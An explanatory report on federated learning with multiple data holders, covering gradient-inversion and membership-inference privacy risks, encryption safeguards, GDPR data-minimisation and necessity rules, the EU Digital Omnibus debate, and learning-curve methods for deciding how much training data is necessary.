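# Privacy budgets and legal data limits in collaborative machine learning

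## Training one model on data that several parties hold

Collaborative machine learning means training one model on data held by several parties, such as hospitals, banks or millions of phone owners, who do not give each other their raw records. They face two kinds of limit that are easy to confuse. Data protection law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits the personal data that goes into training to what is necessary for a stated purpose. A privacy budget applies to what comes out of training. It is a number taken from a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, and it caps how much all the results computed from a dataset may together reveal about any one person.

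Parties train together mostly because none of them has enough data alone. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) attributes the scattering of data to privacy legislation, concerns about ownership, and the difficulty of making different organisations' systems work together. Rare diseases are the clearest case. A briefing on federated learning from the EU's data protection supervisor (European Union, 2025) gives the example of brain tumours, for which no single site had enough data to train a model.

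In the Cancer AI Alliance, four US cancer centres train shared models while each keeps its patients' records behind its own firewall. The alliance's first eight projects draw on data from more than a million patients, according to *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* in Becker's Hospital Review.

In a smaller, hypothetical federation, four hospitals each have records for 2,500 patients, or 10,000 records in total. They want a model that predicts who will develop a certain disease from age, blood pressure and laboratory results, but none of them may send its records to the others.

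### One round of federated learning

The usual method is federated learning, in which each party computes model updates on its own data and a server combines them. A round starts when the server sends all four hospitals the same model, which is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients' data and measures how wrong the predictions are. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error.

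In the FedSGD variant, the hospital returns that one gradient. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, it uses the gradient to adjust its copy of the model, repeats this many times with a new gradient each time, and returns only the net result.

The server then averages. If hospital k has n_k patients and returns the value w_k for some weight, the new shared value is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + n₄w₄) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄).

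Suppose the hospitals return weights of 0.30, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.36. Their datasets are the same size, so the new weight is the plain average, 0.32. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No More Guessing* that federations typically weight parties by dataset size, as here, or equally. When dataset sizes differ, the weighting method affects which hospital's patients influence the model most. The server sends the averaged model back to the hospitals, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is good enough.

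One of the cancer alliance's projects, led by Fred Hutch in Seattle, follows this pattern closely. Its model is meant to pick out patients whose bone metastases need early radiation (Fred Hutch, 2026). Researchers use Fred Hutch data to settle the model's structure, then send it to the other centres. Each centre trains the model on about 70% of its own de-identified records and keeps the rest to test the merged model on patients who weren't in the training data.

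### What an update gives away

No record leaves any hospital in this procedure. But a gradient is computed from the records, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the records from the gradient.

In the simplest case, the server can recover a patient's data from the gradient by division. Many networks begin with a layer of units that each multiply the inputs by weights, add a constant (the bias), and pass the result on only if it is positive. When a single patient with inputs x activates such a unit, the gradient for its weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c is a number the server does not know in advance. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x. For example, if the patient is 71 years old with a blood pressure of 150, and c is 0.02, the server receives 1.42, 3.00 and 0.02. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives exactly 71 and 150.

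With 2,500 patients in the batch, each unit's gradient is a sum over every patient who activated it, so the division yields a useless blend of their records. Gradient inversion attacks try to separate such blends. Diana and colleagues study a malicious server that sets the weights it sends out so that the units act as parallel cuts through the data. The server compares neighbouring units to find what lies in the slice between their cuts, and moves the cuts each round until every slice contains one record. It uses an algebraic test to certify when a slice contains only one record, so it knows which reconstructions are real. Within 11 rounds, the attack recovered all 2,048 of one client's census income records.

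*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows that a server can recover training records from gradients without tampering with the network. The attack recovers records whose contributions are not mixed with others, then subtracts those contributions from the total, which isolates more records to recover. On an untampered network, it recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, but only 17.5% at 256 images. On phone-sensor data, which are more like a hospital table, it recovered every record in a batch of 64 and just under half in a batch of 128.

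Both results come from small, fully connected networks, and the main figures assume clients that return a single gradient. Researchers disagree about how far the results carry over to other settings. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct images from the updates of modern vision models, using an attack that searches for an input whose gradient matches the observed one. They conclude that success is improbable in performance-optimised configurations, even when the batch is a single image. But they assume an honest server and study only images, and they leave open whether the finding holds for other data. The four hospitals have tables of numbers, for which small fully connected networks are a common choice, so their situation is closer to the case that favours attackers than to the one Valadi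 and colleagues tested.

The uncertainty has already affected at least one project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the providers did not extend the project.

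### Hiding the updates

Four tools keep the server, or whoever does the computing, from seeing individual contributions.

**Secure aggregation** lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel when it adds all the updates together.

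**Homomorphic encryption** allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The hospitals encrypt their updates, the server adds the ciphertexts without being able to read them, and only the holders of the secret key can decrypt the total.

In **multi-party computation**, each hospital splits its data into random-looking shares, one for each of several servers, and the servers jointly compute the result. The servers' operators can recover the inputs only if enough of them collude.

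A **trusted execution environment** is a sealed-off area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to read. The hospitals check a signed statement from the chip about which program is running inside, then send encrypted data. They have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these environments by measuring side effects such as timing.

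In *SoK*, a survey of these cryptographic methods, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) found that training entirely on encrypted data can be a thousand times slower than ordinary training. Encrypted federated learning was about ten times faster than fully encrypted training, but it exposed the combined update in every round.

Secure aggregation makes gradient inversion harder but leaves the attacker with the same kind of problem, because the sum of four FedSGD gradients is itself a gradient over a batch of 10,000. With only four hospitals, the sum also hides little from insiders, because any three can pool their updates and subtract them from the total to recover the fourth's.

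Capano and colleagues distinguish input confidentiality, which means that nobody sees the data during training, from output privacy, which means that the result does not reveal the data. All four tools provide input confidentiality. Even with perfect cryptography, the hospitals end up with a finished model that they presumably mean to use, and that model may still reveal the data.

### What a finished model gives away

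A finished model is harder to attack than a stream of updates. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that someone who sees only the trained model cannot use gradient inversion. Federated learning therefore exposes data to an attack that training in one place would not. Two other attacks are still possible against the trained model.

**Membership inference** means using a model to work out whether a given person's data were used to train it. It works because models tend to be more confident, or make smaller errors, on records they were trained on. If every patient in the training set has HIV, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. In the four-hospital example, where the records cover both sick and healthy patients, membership reveals only that the person was a patient at one of the four hospitals.

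**Data extraction** recovers the training data themselves, which is possible only if the model has memorised them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding particular training sequences in a model's weights, and extraction as getting them back out. A typical test gives a language model the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50.

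Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small language models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that preceded each item. Under ordinary training, two models reproduced at least half of the items planted 10 times. A third reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth never did. This pattern is a concern for hospitals because the patients who are ill most often are the ones whose details recur most often in the files.

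Models other than language models are also at risk. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that Ferry and colleagues rebuilt a training set exactly or almost exactly from a released random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The evidence for neural networks is more mixed. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that, for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many false training sets fit the trained network as well as the true one does.

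The amount that medical models memorise varies widely. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the health records of 228,508 patients, with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record. No clinical pattern predicts these labels, so a model that can recover them must have memorised them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549. A second model, deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, scored 1.000.

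In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues attacked LORIS, a published model that predicts response to cancer immunotherapy and is hosted on a US government website. Through its public interface, they recovered the model's parameters and identified the patient groups used to train it. In models they trained for the same task, they could detect the presence of a group of 35 patients among hundreds to thousands. Detecting a group is easier than detecting one person, but a group of 35 people with rare tumours gives its members little anonymity.

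Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) reviewed the most influential membership inference attacks in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* and found that none of them poses a real threat under realistic conditions. Much of their argument is about base rates. If 100 of 1,000 people were in the training set, an attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of everyone else flags 10 people correctly and 9 wrongly, so anyone it flags can plausibly deny having been included. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95%.

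The attack's accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, however. They assume that 10% of candidates are members. An insurer who already knows that someone attended a clinic at one of the four hospitals might start from 50%, in which case the same attack is right ten times out of eleven (though the insurer also has less to learn). So the risk is real, but it varies enormously with the model, the data and what the attacker already knows.

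### Three questions a limit can address

Suppose someone tells the four hospitals to limit their use of patient data. That could mean at least three things.

A legal data limit could apply to the number of records used in training. That number is 10,000 here, and federated learning does not change it. The European Union briefing states in a footnote that the method reduces what the parties send to each other but does not affect how much data each party trains on locally.

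Data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against using more personal data than the purpose requires, concerns whether each record was necessary. The number of records alone can't settle this, because ten thousand patients may be far too many for a common disease and too few for a rare one. If the model stops improving after 6,000 patients, the hospitals used the other 4,000 people's records unnecessarily, even if no details ever leak. Home addresses are also unnecessary if they have no bearing on the prediction.

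A legal data limit could instead apply to how much the output reveals about a person. In that case, using fewer records can make the output reveal more. If each hospital cut its contribution from 2,500 patients to 250, each remaining patient would have more influence on the model, which might memorise more about them. Stibbe and colleagues' two models are consistent with that, but they deliberately overtrained the small one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

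A privacy budget limits only the answer to this last question. The hospitals could stay within a very strict budget and still train on 10,000 records when they needed only 5,000.

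## What data protection law limits, and why it sets no number

The GDPR sets no maximum number of records for training a model. Instead, its rules exclude some records, or parts of records, from the training set. How much they exclude depends mostly on the model's purpose, so the same 10,000 patient records can be lawful for one model and excessive for another.

The rules apply to personal data, meaning information about a person who can be identified from it alone or by combining it with other information. If the four hospitals replace names with codes, their records are still personal data as long as each hospital can match the codes to patients. The controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data, must follow the rules and be able to prove it.

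### The rules that shrink a training set

**Data minimisation**, in Article 5, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. It applies to whole records as well as to details such as home addresses. If the disease occurs only in adults, the hospitals have no reason to include children's records.

The requirement that data be "adequate" can also justify using more of it. If the four hospitals together have only 30 patients over 85, a model trained on their records will probably predict badly for that age group, and more records would help. The EU's national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board accepts that developers may process personal data to avoid bias and errors, provided that they state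 this aim clearly and that other data, such as synthetic data, would not achieve it.

**Purpose limitation**, also in Article 5, requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and bars it from reusing the data for incompatible ones. The hospitals took blood pressure readings to treat patients, and training a model is a different purpose. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. Otherwise, the controller has to weigh factors such as the link between the two purposes and the consequences for the people concerned. Hospitals building a warning tool for their own wards would be able to show compatibility much more easily than hospitals building a model to sell to life insurers.

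**Storage limitation**, the third of the Article 5 rules that matter here, forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, though it allows longer storage for research. This limits how far back a training set can reach. If a hospital has to delete records after ten years, it cannot follow a disease that takes twenty years to develop. The rule also applies to copies. Once the hospitals have trained and tested the model, they may have no reason to keep the table they extracted for training, even though they must keep the patient files it came from.

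Article 6 requires any processing to have at least one of six **legal bases**: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests. Without one, the hospitals may not lawfully use any records. The choice of basis can also change the size of the training set. If the hospitals rely on consent and 60% of patients agree, they have 6,000 records, and the patients who agreed may differ medically from those who didn't.

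Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing **special categories** of data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of care, and scientific research under EU or national law. The hospitals therefore need an Article 9 exception as well as an Article 6 basis. Member states can add conditions for health data, so a project that is lawful without consent in one country may need consent in another.

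Patients can also object to the use of their data under Article 21, on grounds relating to their particular situation, when the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. The controller must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the patient's interests. Article 17 gives patients a right to erasure in certain cases, for example when the controller no longer needs the data or when a patient withdraws the consent on which the processing depended. This right does not apply where erasure would make research impossible or seriously impair it.

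These two rights work better before training than after. If 50 patients successfully object beforehand, the hospitals train on 9,950 records. If they object afterwards, the hospitals can delete the 50 records, but the model's weights already reflect them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques.

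### Legitimate interests and the meaning of "necessary"

Private organisations that train models often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, because it doesn't require them to ask everyone's permission. Public authorities may not use this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital would normally rely on the one for tasks in the public interest. The legitimate interests test is still useful here because the EDPB has explained in most detail under that test what "necessary" means for AI training.

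Suppose several banks want to train a fraud detector together. They have to satisfy three conditions.

1. They must pursue a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly articulated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the detection of fraudulent behaviour as an example of an interest that may qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. It has to be capable of achieving the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it.
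3. The interests and rights of the people whose data the banks use must not override the banks' interest. This balancing test takes in how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern, and whether those people could reasonably expect this use.

The second condition comes closest to a limit on quantity. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB tells national authorities to compare the volume of personal data a developer intends to use with less intrusive alternatives that are reasonably available. Using personal data is unnecessary if the developer could achieve the purpose with a model that involves none. Authorities should also pay particular attention to whether the amount of data is proportionate to the interest the developer is pursuing.

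A less intrusive alternative could involve fewer people, fewer details about each person, data that are harder to trace to anyone, or a different way of training. If federated learning gives the banks as good a fraud detector as pooling their customers' transactions would, pooling is difficult to defend as necessary. The EDPB adds that technical safeguards can help a developer meet the necessity condition by making people harder to identify, and it names differential privacy as one of them. A privacy budget may therefore count in the banks' favour.

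The sources that the EDPB relies on differ on how good the alternative has to be. The main text of the opinion refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". A footnote quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, on a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents. He thought it enough for the alternative "to be able to perform adequately", even if the register was more effective or convenient. The Court, however, accepted that a central register could be necessary if it let the German authorities apply the residence rules more effectively.

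This matters for training data because a smaller dataset is a less intrusive alternative to a bigger one. If the smaller dataset has to produce an equally good model, even a slight improvement from extra records is a reason to include them. If an adequate model is enough, the developer has to stop adding records once the model works well enough for its purpose.

### Does a ceiling follow?

The GDPR lets a controller use only the data that its purpose requires, but the controller states that purpose, and more data usually improves a model. In the argument over whether the GDPR caps training data, someone could therefore conclude that it sets no real cap, because a controller that wants a better model can always say that it needs more data.

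The rule about necessary data is law, and the controller does state the purpose, within limits. The premise about more data is empirical and only roughly true. Each additional batch of records tends to help less than the one before, and eventually the improvement may be too small to detect.

Whether there is a ceiling then depends on how the purpose defines success. Let q(n) be the quality of a model trained on n records, and let q_min be the lowest quality that serves the purpose. The necessary number of records is

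n* = the smallest n for which q(n) ≥ q_min.

Suppose the hospitals' model would catch 78% of future cases if they trained it on 2,000 records, 84% on 6,000, and 85% on 10,000. If doctors need a tool that catches at least 84%, and the model can't reach that level with fewer than 6,000 records, n* is 6,000 and the other 4,000 are unnecessary. If the stated purpose is to catch as many cases as possible, there is no q_min, all 10,000 records are useful, and the hospitals have a reason to look for a fifth partner.

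The law therefore implies a ceiling only when combined with a performance target and a learning curve, and that ceiling differs for each model. An authority that took the Advocate General's view of necessity could ask the hospitals to settle for a target, but one that insisted on equal effectiveness would find it harder to object to the last 4,000 records.

Proportionality can still limit an open-ended purpose. If 500 people in the area develop the disease each year, raising detection from 84% to 85% means catching five more cases a year by using 4,000 more people's records. That may be well justified for a fatal disease with an effective early treatment, but may not be for a mild condition. The GDPR requires somebody to make and defend that judgment, but it doesn't specify how many more people's records can be used for each additional case caught.

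The EDPB's most recent guidance, its draft guidelines of July 2026, fits this reading. The EDPB states that data minimisation prohibits processing data that are not necessary, relevant or adequate, but does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. Before collection begins, the developer has to assess whether the data meet these criteria, and the guidelines list the steps the EDPB expects.

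Before collecting anything, the developer should consider synthetic data, define precise collection criteria, make an inventory of the data, and filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions or locations. In some cases it should also leave out whole websites, such as those used mainly by minors. During and after collection, it should remove items with a recognisable format, such as social security numbers, and anonymise, pseudonymise or replace personal data where feasible. The EDPB says that narrowing the criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial to the necessity condition.

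These guidelines cover private companies that scrape the web and expressly exclude an organisation's own data, so they apply to the hospitals only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because the same minimisation rule applies to both. The hospitals might set precise criteria by including only adults who had a particular blood test in the past five years, and they would filter the data by removing addresses, phone numbers and free-text notes.

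The EDPB relies little on counting when it assesses legitimate interests, and two of its examples give no number of people, pages or recordings. In the first, a developer of text-generating AI uses only freely accessible pages whose authors clearly meant them to be public. It also limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. The board thinks such a developer may generally pass the balancing test. In the second, an organisation that collects many public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no additional measures to protect them cannot rely on legitimate interests.

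### Can a broad purpose empty the rule?

Because the necessary amount of data depends on the purpose, and the controller writes the purpose, a controller could try to justify keeping everything by writing a purpose as broad as "to develop artificial intelligence".

A purpose such as "healthcare AI" is not specific enough. The EDPB tells authorities to expect some detail about the type of model, what it should be able to do, and what the developer already knows about its deployment. That includes whether the developer plans to use the model internally or sell it, and whether it is mainly for research or commercial use. An authority could ask a hospital that wrote only "healthcare AI" which disease the model is for and which doctors would use it.

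A controller with a broad purpose must still look for less intrusive means. The EDPB cites another Advocate General, Rantos, for the point that processing is not necessary merely because it is useful to the controller. In the balancing test, the more people a project covers, and the further it departs from what they expected when they handed over their data, the harder it is for the controller to show that its interest prevails.

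These replies largely answer the objection for narrow models such as the hospitals', which has a defined job, but the objection is largely right about general-purpose models such as large language models. When a developer has not yet decided a model's precise use, the EDPB recommends describing the objective of the development, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. That description rules out very little data, because nearly any text is relevant to a model that is supposed to handle any text. In practice, minimisation then means excluding kinds of data, such as medical forums or children's websites, and it offers little guidance on whether ten billion pages would have done as well as twenty billion.

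### Who answers for the limit

When four hospitals and a server train one model, someone has to be able to show that the 10,000 records were necessary. That responsibility depends on who actually makes the decisions. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB says that each party's role should be classified from the facts of the case. In its example, two organisations decide together to develop a model and agree on the criteria for collecting data. One then gathers the data and the other trains the model. They are joint controllers for both activities because they determined the purposes and means together.

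The same reasoning would give the following roles in the hospitals' project.

| Who does what | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Each hospital keeps records to treat its own patients | Sole controller of those records |
| The four hospitals together choose the disease, the patient criteria and the model | Joint controllers for the training |
| A technology company averages the updates on the hospitals' written instructions | Processor, acting for the hospitals |
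| The same company uses the updates or the model to improve its own product | Controller for that use |

The last two rows apply only if the updates or the model contain personal data. The European Union briefing on federated learning says controllers must assess case by case whether they do.

A hospital can be jointly responsible for records it never sees. In 2018, in cases about a Facebook fan page and notes taken by Jehovah's Witnesses, the Court of Justice held that joint controllers need not all have access to the data. Keeping records behind four firewalls therefore doesn't split the responsibility four ways. Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on who handles which duties, but a patient can exercise their rights against any of them regardless of that agreement.

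Federated learning makes one of those duties harder. The European Union briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, points out that data below a certain quality are not necessary for training, and that nobody in a federation can check the quality of the training data as a whole because the data are never gathered in one place. Each hospital can see that it doesn't need its own patients' addresses, but it can't see by itself that 300 of its patients also appear in another hospital's records, or that the other three hospitals already have enough cases of a common form of the disease.

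Two checks could partly remedy this. The hospitals could look for duplicate patients using private set intersection, a cryptographic method described in the briefing that finds the elements two datasets share without either party handing over its data. They could also have the server add one hospital's update at a time and check whether the shared model improves, which the briefing presents as a test of data quality. If adding the fourth hospital's update does not improve the model, that is some evidence that its 2,500 records were not needed. Someone has to decide to run these checks and act on the results, and the agreement between the joint controllers is the natural place to settle who does so.

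According to the European Union briefing, federated learning can also help controllers prevent unlawful reuse of data, because they keep control of their own records. The briefing makes clear that each hospital training locally must still have a valid legal basis and minimise the data it uses on its own premises.

### California and Maryland

American state laws use similar words but can define the relevant purpose differently. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to collect and use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, whether a purpose qualifies depends partly on what consumers would reasonably expect. A business still has considerable freedom to choose its purpose, much as it does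 under the GDPR.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, is stricter. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service that the consumer has requested. It may collect, process or share sensitive data, including health data, only if doing so is strictly necessary for that product or service. In California, a fitness app company that wanted to use heart-rate data to train a model for a future product could try to justify this as a disclosed purpose that its users would expect. In Maryland, it would have to show that the training was strictly necessary for the app its users had already requested, which would usually be difficult.

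Neither law sets a number. If the hospitals were in the United States, neither law would generally apply to their patient records, because both exempt health information covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is now considering whether to add a provision on AI training to the GDPR. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 88c would clarify that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for training, testing and validating AI systems. The Commission's proposed safeguards included data minimisation when choosing sources and an unconditional right to object.

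The EDPB and the EDPS responded in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026. They supported several parts of the package but wanted more clarity about the scope of a related exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems incidentally.

By mid-April, the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, had taken an explicit stance against Article 88c, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. But a draft of 21 May contained new wording similar to Article 88c, according to Tar and Newman (2026) in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described a compromise without the legal basis for AI. Most of what remained of this and other reforms had moved into guidance and recitals, which are explanatory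 passages without the force of an article.

The governments had expected to agree at the end of June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the Council adopted its negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/2026, which restored the provision as Article 88bis.

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the text allows developers and operators of AI to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that legal basis. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis. That would widen the right somewhat, since people whose data is processed under a contract, for example, generally have no such right now. But the right would be weaker than the unconditional one in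 the Commission's version.

A narrow exception would allow sensitive data in training data only if their presence is incidental and residual. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would not help the four hospitals, which use health data on purpose and would still need one of the existing exceptions in Article 9.

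Businesses want the reform mainly because they find the present rules costly and uncertain. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, a coalition of trade associations complained that overlapping and often contradictory rules hamper innovation, and urged the member states not to weaken the package. The new article would settle whether developers can lawfully rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Cornelißen notes that many already do, but that the legality of this has been disputed.

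The Vienna privacy group noyb (2026) argues in *AI* that it would settle far too much. On its reading, a company's interest would automatically be presumed to prevail whenever the company processes data "in the context of AI", including decades-old social media posts and data about people who were never its customers. The group dismisses the added safeguards as duties that would apply anyway, and expects large American companies that already hold enormous amounts of data to benefit most.

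European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, also opposes the clause, which its critics call a blanket permission (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Some governments also objected. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR is supposed to be technology-neutral, and that singling out AI would end this neutrality.

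The defenders of the clause and noyb disagree about whether its reference to Article 6 includes the whole three-step test. If it does, as Cornelißen argues, the article mostly confirms what the EDPB accepted in 2024, and a developer would still have to show necessity. That reading seems more natural, because the clause names this legal basis. But noyb's concern is still reasonable, because a statute that singles out AI gives every developer an extra argument when an authority weighs the developer's interests against other people's. On either reading, data minimisation under Article 5 applies whatever the legal basis, so a bank that used twice as many records as its fraud detector needed would still be in breach.

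According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but noyb lists Germany among the mandate's supporters. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact assessment, and have little to do with AI training.

The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. A draft report described in MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* would strengthen privacy protections and drop some measures meant to ease compliance. The two members handling the proposal disagree. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as saying that she accepts no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation and believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows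 them to use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission.

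## Measuring how much data a model needs

Since about 2020, computer scientists have tried to make the legal term "necessary" measurable. The basic experiment is to remove some data, retrain the model and see how much worse it performs. If it performs no worse, that model did not need the data. The studies differ mainly in what they remove and whose loss in performance they count.

### Rows, columns and transformations

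Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into three types in their survey *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*. If the four hospitals' data were one table with a row for each patient, **horizontal minimisation** would delete rows. **Vertical minimisation** would delete columns or blur their contents, for example by replacing dates of birth with age bands or adding random noise. **Transformative minimisation** would convert the records into something people cannot read, such as the updates that hospitals send in federated learning.

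Using fewer records and making records less detailed protect different people. If the hospitals train on 6,000 patients instead of 10,000, the model cannot reveal anything from the records of the 4,000 left out, but the 6,000 it was trained on are no safer than before. Replacing dates of birth with age bands gives all 10,000 some protection.

According to the literature review *Privacy Engineering* (2026), engineers mostly minimise data by choosing where to process it and what to disclose, rather than by cleaning it up afterwards. Federated learning fits that pattern, but the hospitals' use of it does not show that they needed all 10,000 records.

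The benefit also depends on where someone might gain access to the data. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues distinguish six such points, which would look like this for a hospital.

| Point of access | What someone there could see |
|---|---|
| Collection for training | Patients' details as the hospital gathers them |
| After preparation for training | The table the hospital has cleaned and trimmed |
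| Collection for a prediction | A new patient's details as they come in |
| After preparation for a prediction | The trimmed version, just before it reaches the model |
| Storage | Whatever the hospital keeps |
| The model | The finished model and its predictions |

Deleting rows from a table the hospital has already collected does not protect patients at the first point. It also does not protect them when the hospital uses the model, because a patient who wants a prediction has to supply their own data. Asking coarser questions helps at all six points, because the hospital cannot leak a date of birth it never collected. Differential privacy usually adds noise during training, and in that form it protects patients only at the last point.

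### How little a recommender system can manage with

The early experiments used recommender systems, for which large public datasets of personal ratings exist. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) used data from about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens who had each rated at least 45 films. The researchers gave the system the full profiles of 70% of the users. For each of the others, the system received only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings and predicted other ratings that the researchers had withheld.

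One algorithm, SVD, describes every user and every film by 30 numbers. With all the data, its typical error was 0.818 points on a scale from 0.5 to 5. With seven randomly chosen ratings per user, which meant withholding 90% of those users' data, the error rose to only 0.843. The error of a second algorithm, which predicts from the 30 most similar users, rose about four times as much, from 0.915 to 1.013. So how much data is "necessary" depends partly on which algorithm the controller chooses.

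These losses look smaller than they are. Biega and colleagues point out that 61% of the ratings in their system data were 3, 3.5 or 4, so predictions made without any data about a user would seldom be far wrong. The system could also learn from the complete profiles of the other 70% of users, so the result does not show that a recommender could be built from a tenth of the data.

### Stopping rules based on learning curves

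Biega and colleagues withheld data that already existed. A controller that wants to stop collecting data in time needs a learning curve, which plots a model's quality against the number of records used to train it. The controller adds a batch of records, trains the model on subsets of different sizes, fits a curve to the results and predicts how much the next batch would improve the model. It stops collecting when the predicted gain falls below a threshold.

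Unlike a fixed performance target, this rule works for an open-ended purpose, such as catching as many cases as possible, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

Suppose the hospitals add 1,000 records at a time, and decide to stop when the next 1,000 would reduce the share of cases the model misses by less than half a percentage point. All the numbers in this example are invented. With 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 records, the model misses 26.8%, 22.0%, 19.5% and 18.0% of cases. Errors in machine learning often fall along a power law, and the one that fits these results is

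missed(n) = 199 × n^(−0.29) per cent.

The table compares the gains this formula predicts with the gains the hospitals would actually get.

| Records used so far | Predicted gain from the next 1,000 (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 6,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 7,000 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 8,000 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Following the formula, the hospitals stop at 8,000 records. If they had known the actual gains, they would have stopped at 6,000. They use the extra 2,000 people's records because they assumed that the curve would keep its shape. Refitting the formula after each batch doesn't correct the error here, because the earlier results, from the steep part of the curve, still dominate the fit.

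Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues found this error in real data in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021). Learning curves tend to have three phases: the model is poor in the first, improves reliably with more data in the second, and hardly improves in the third. The researchers therefore fitted a separate power law to each phase. They argue that collecting data in the third phase would be hard to justify as necessary.

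In one test, on 1,500 people's ratings of businesses on Google, a rule with full hindsight would have collected 42% of the available ratings. Collection stopped at 41% with the three-part curve, 62% with a single power law, and 25% with another common type of curve that flattens out faster. All three curves used the same data and threshold, so a controller could have defended collecting anything from a quarter to nearly two thirds of the ratings as "necessary" by picking a curve.

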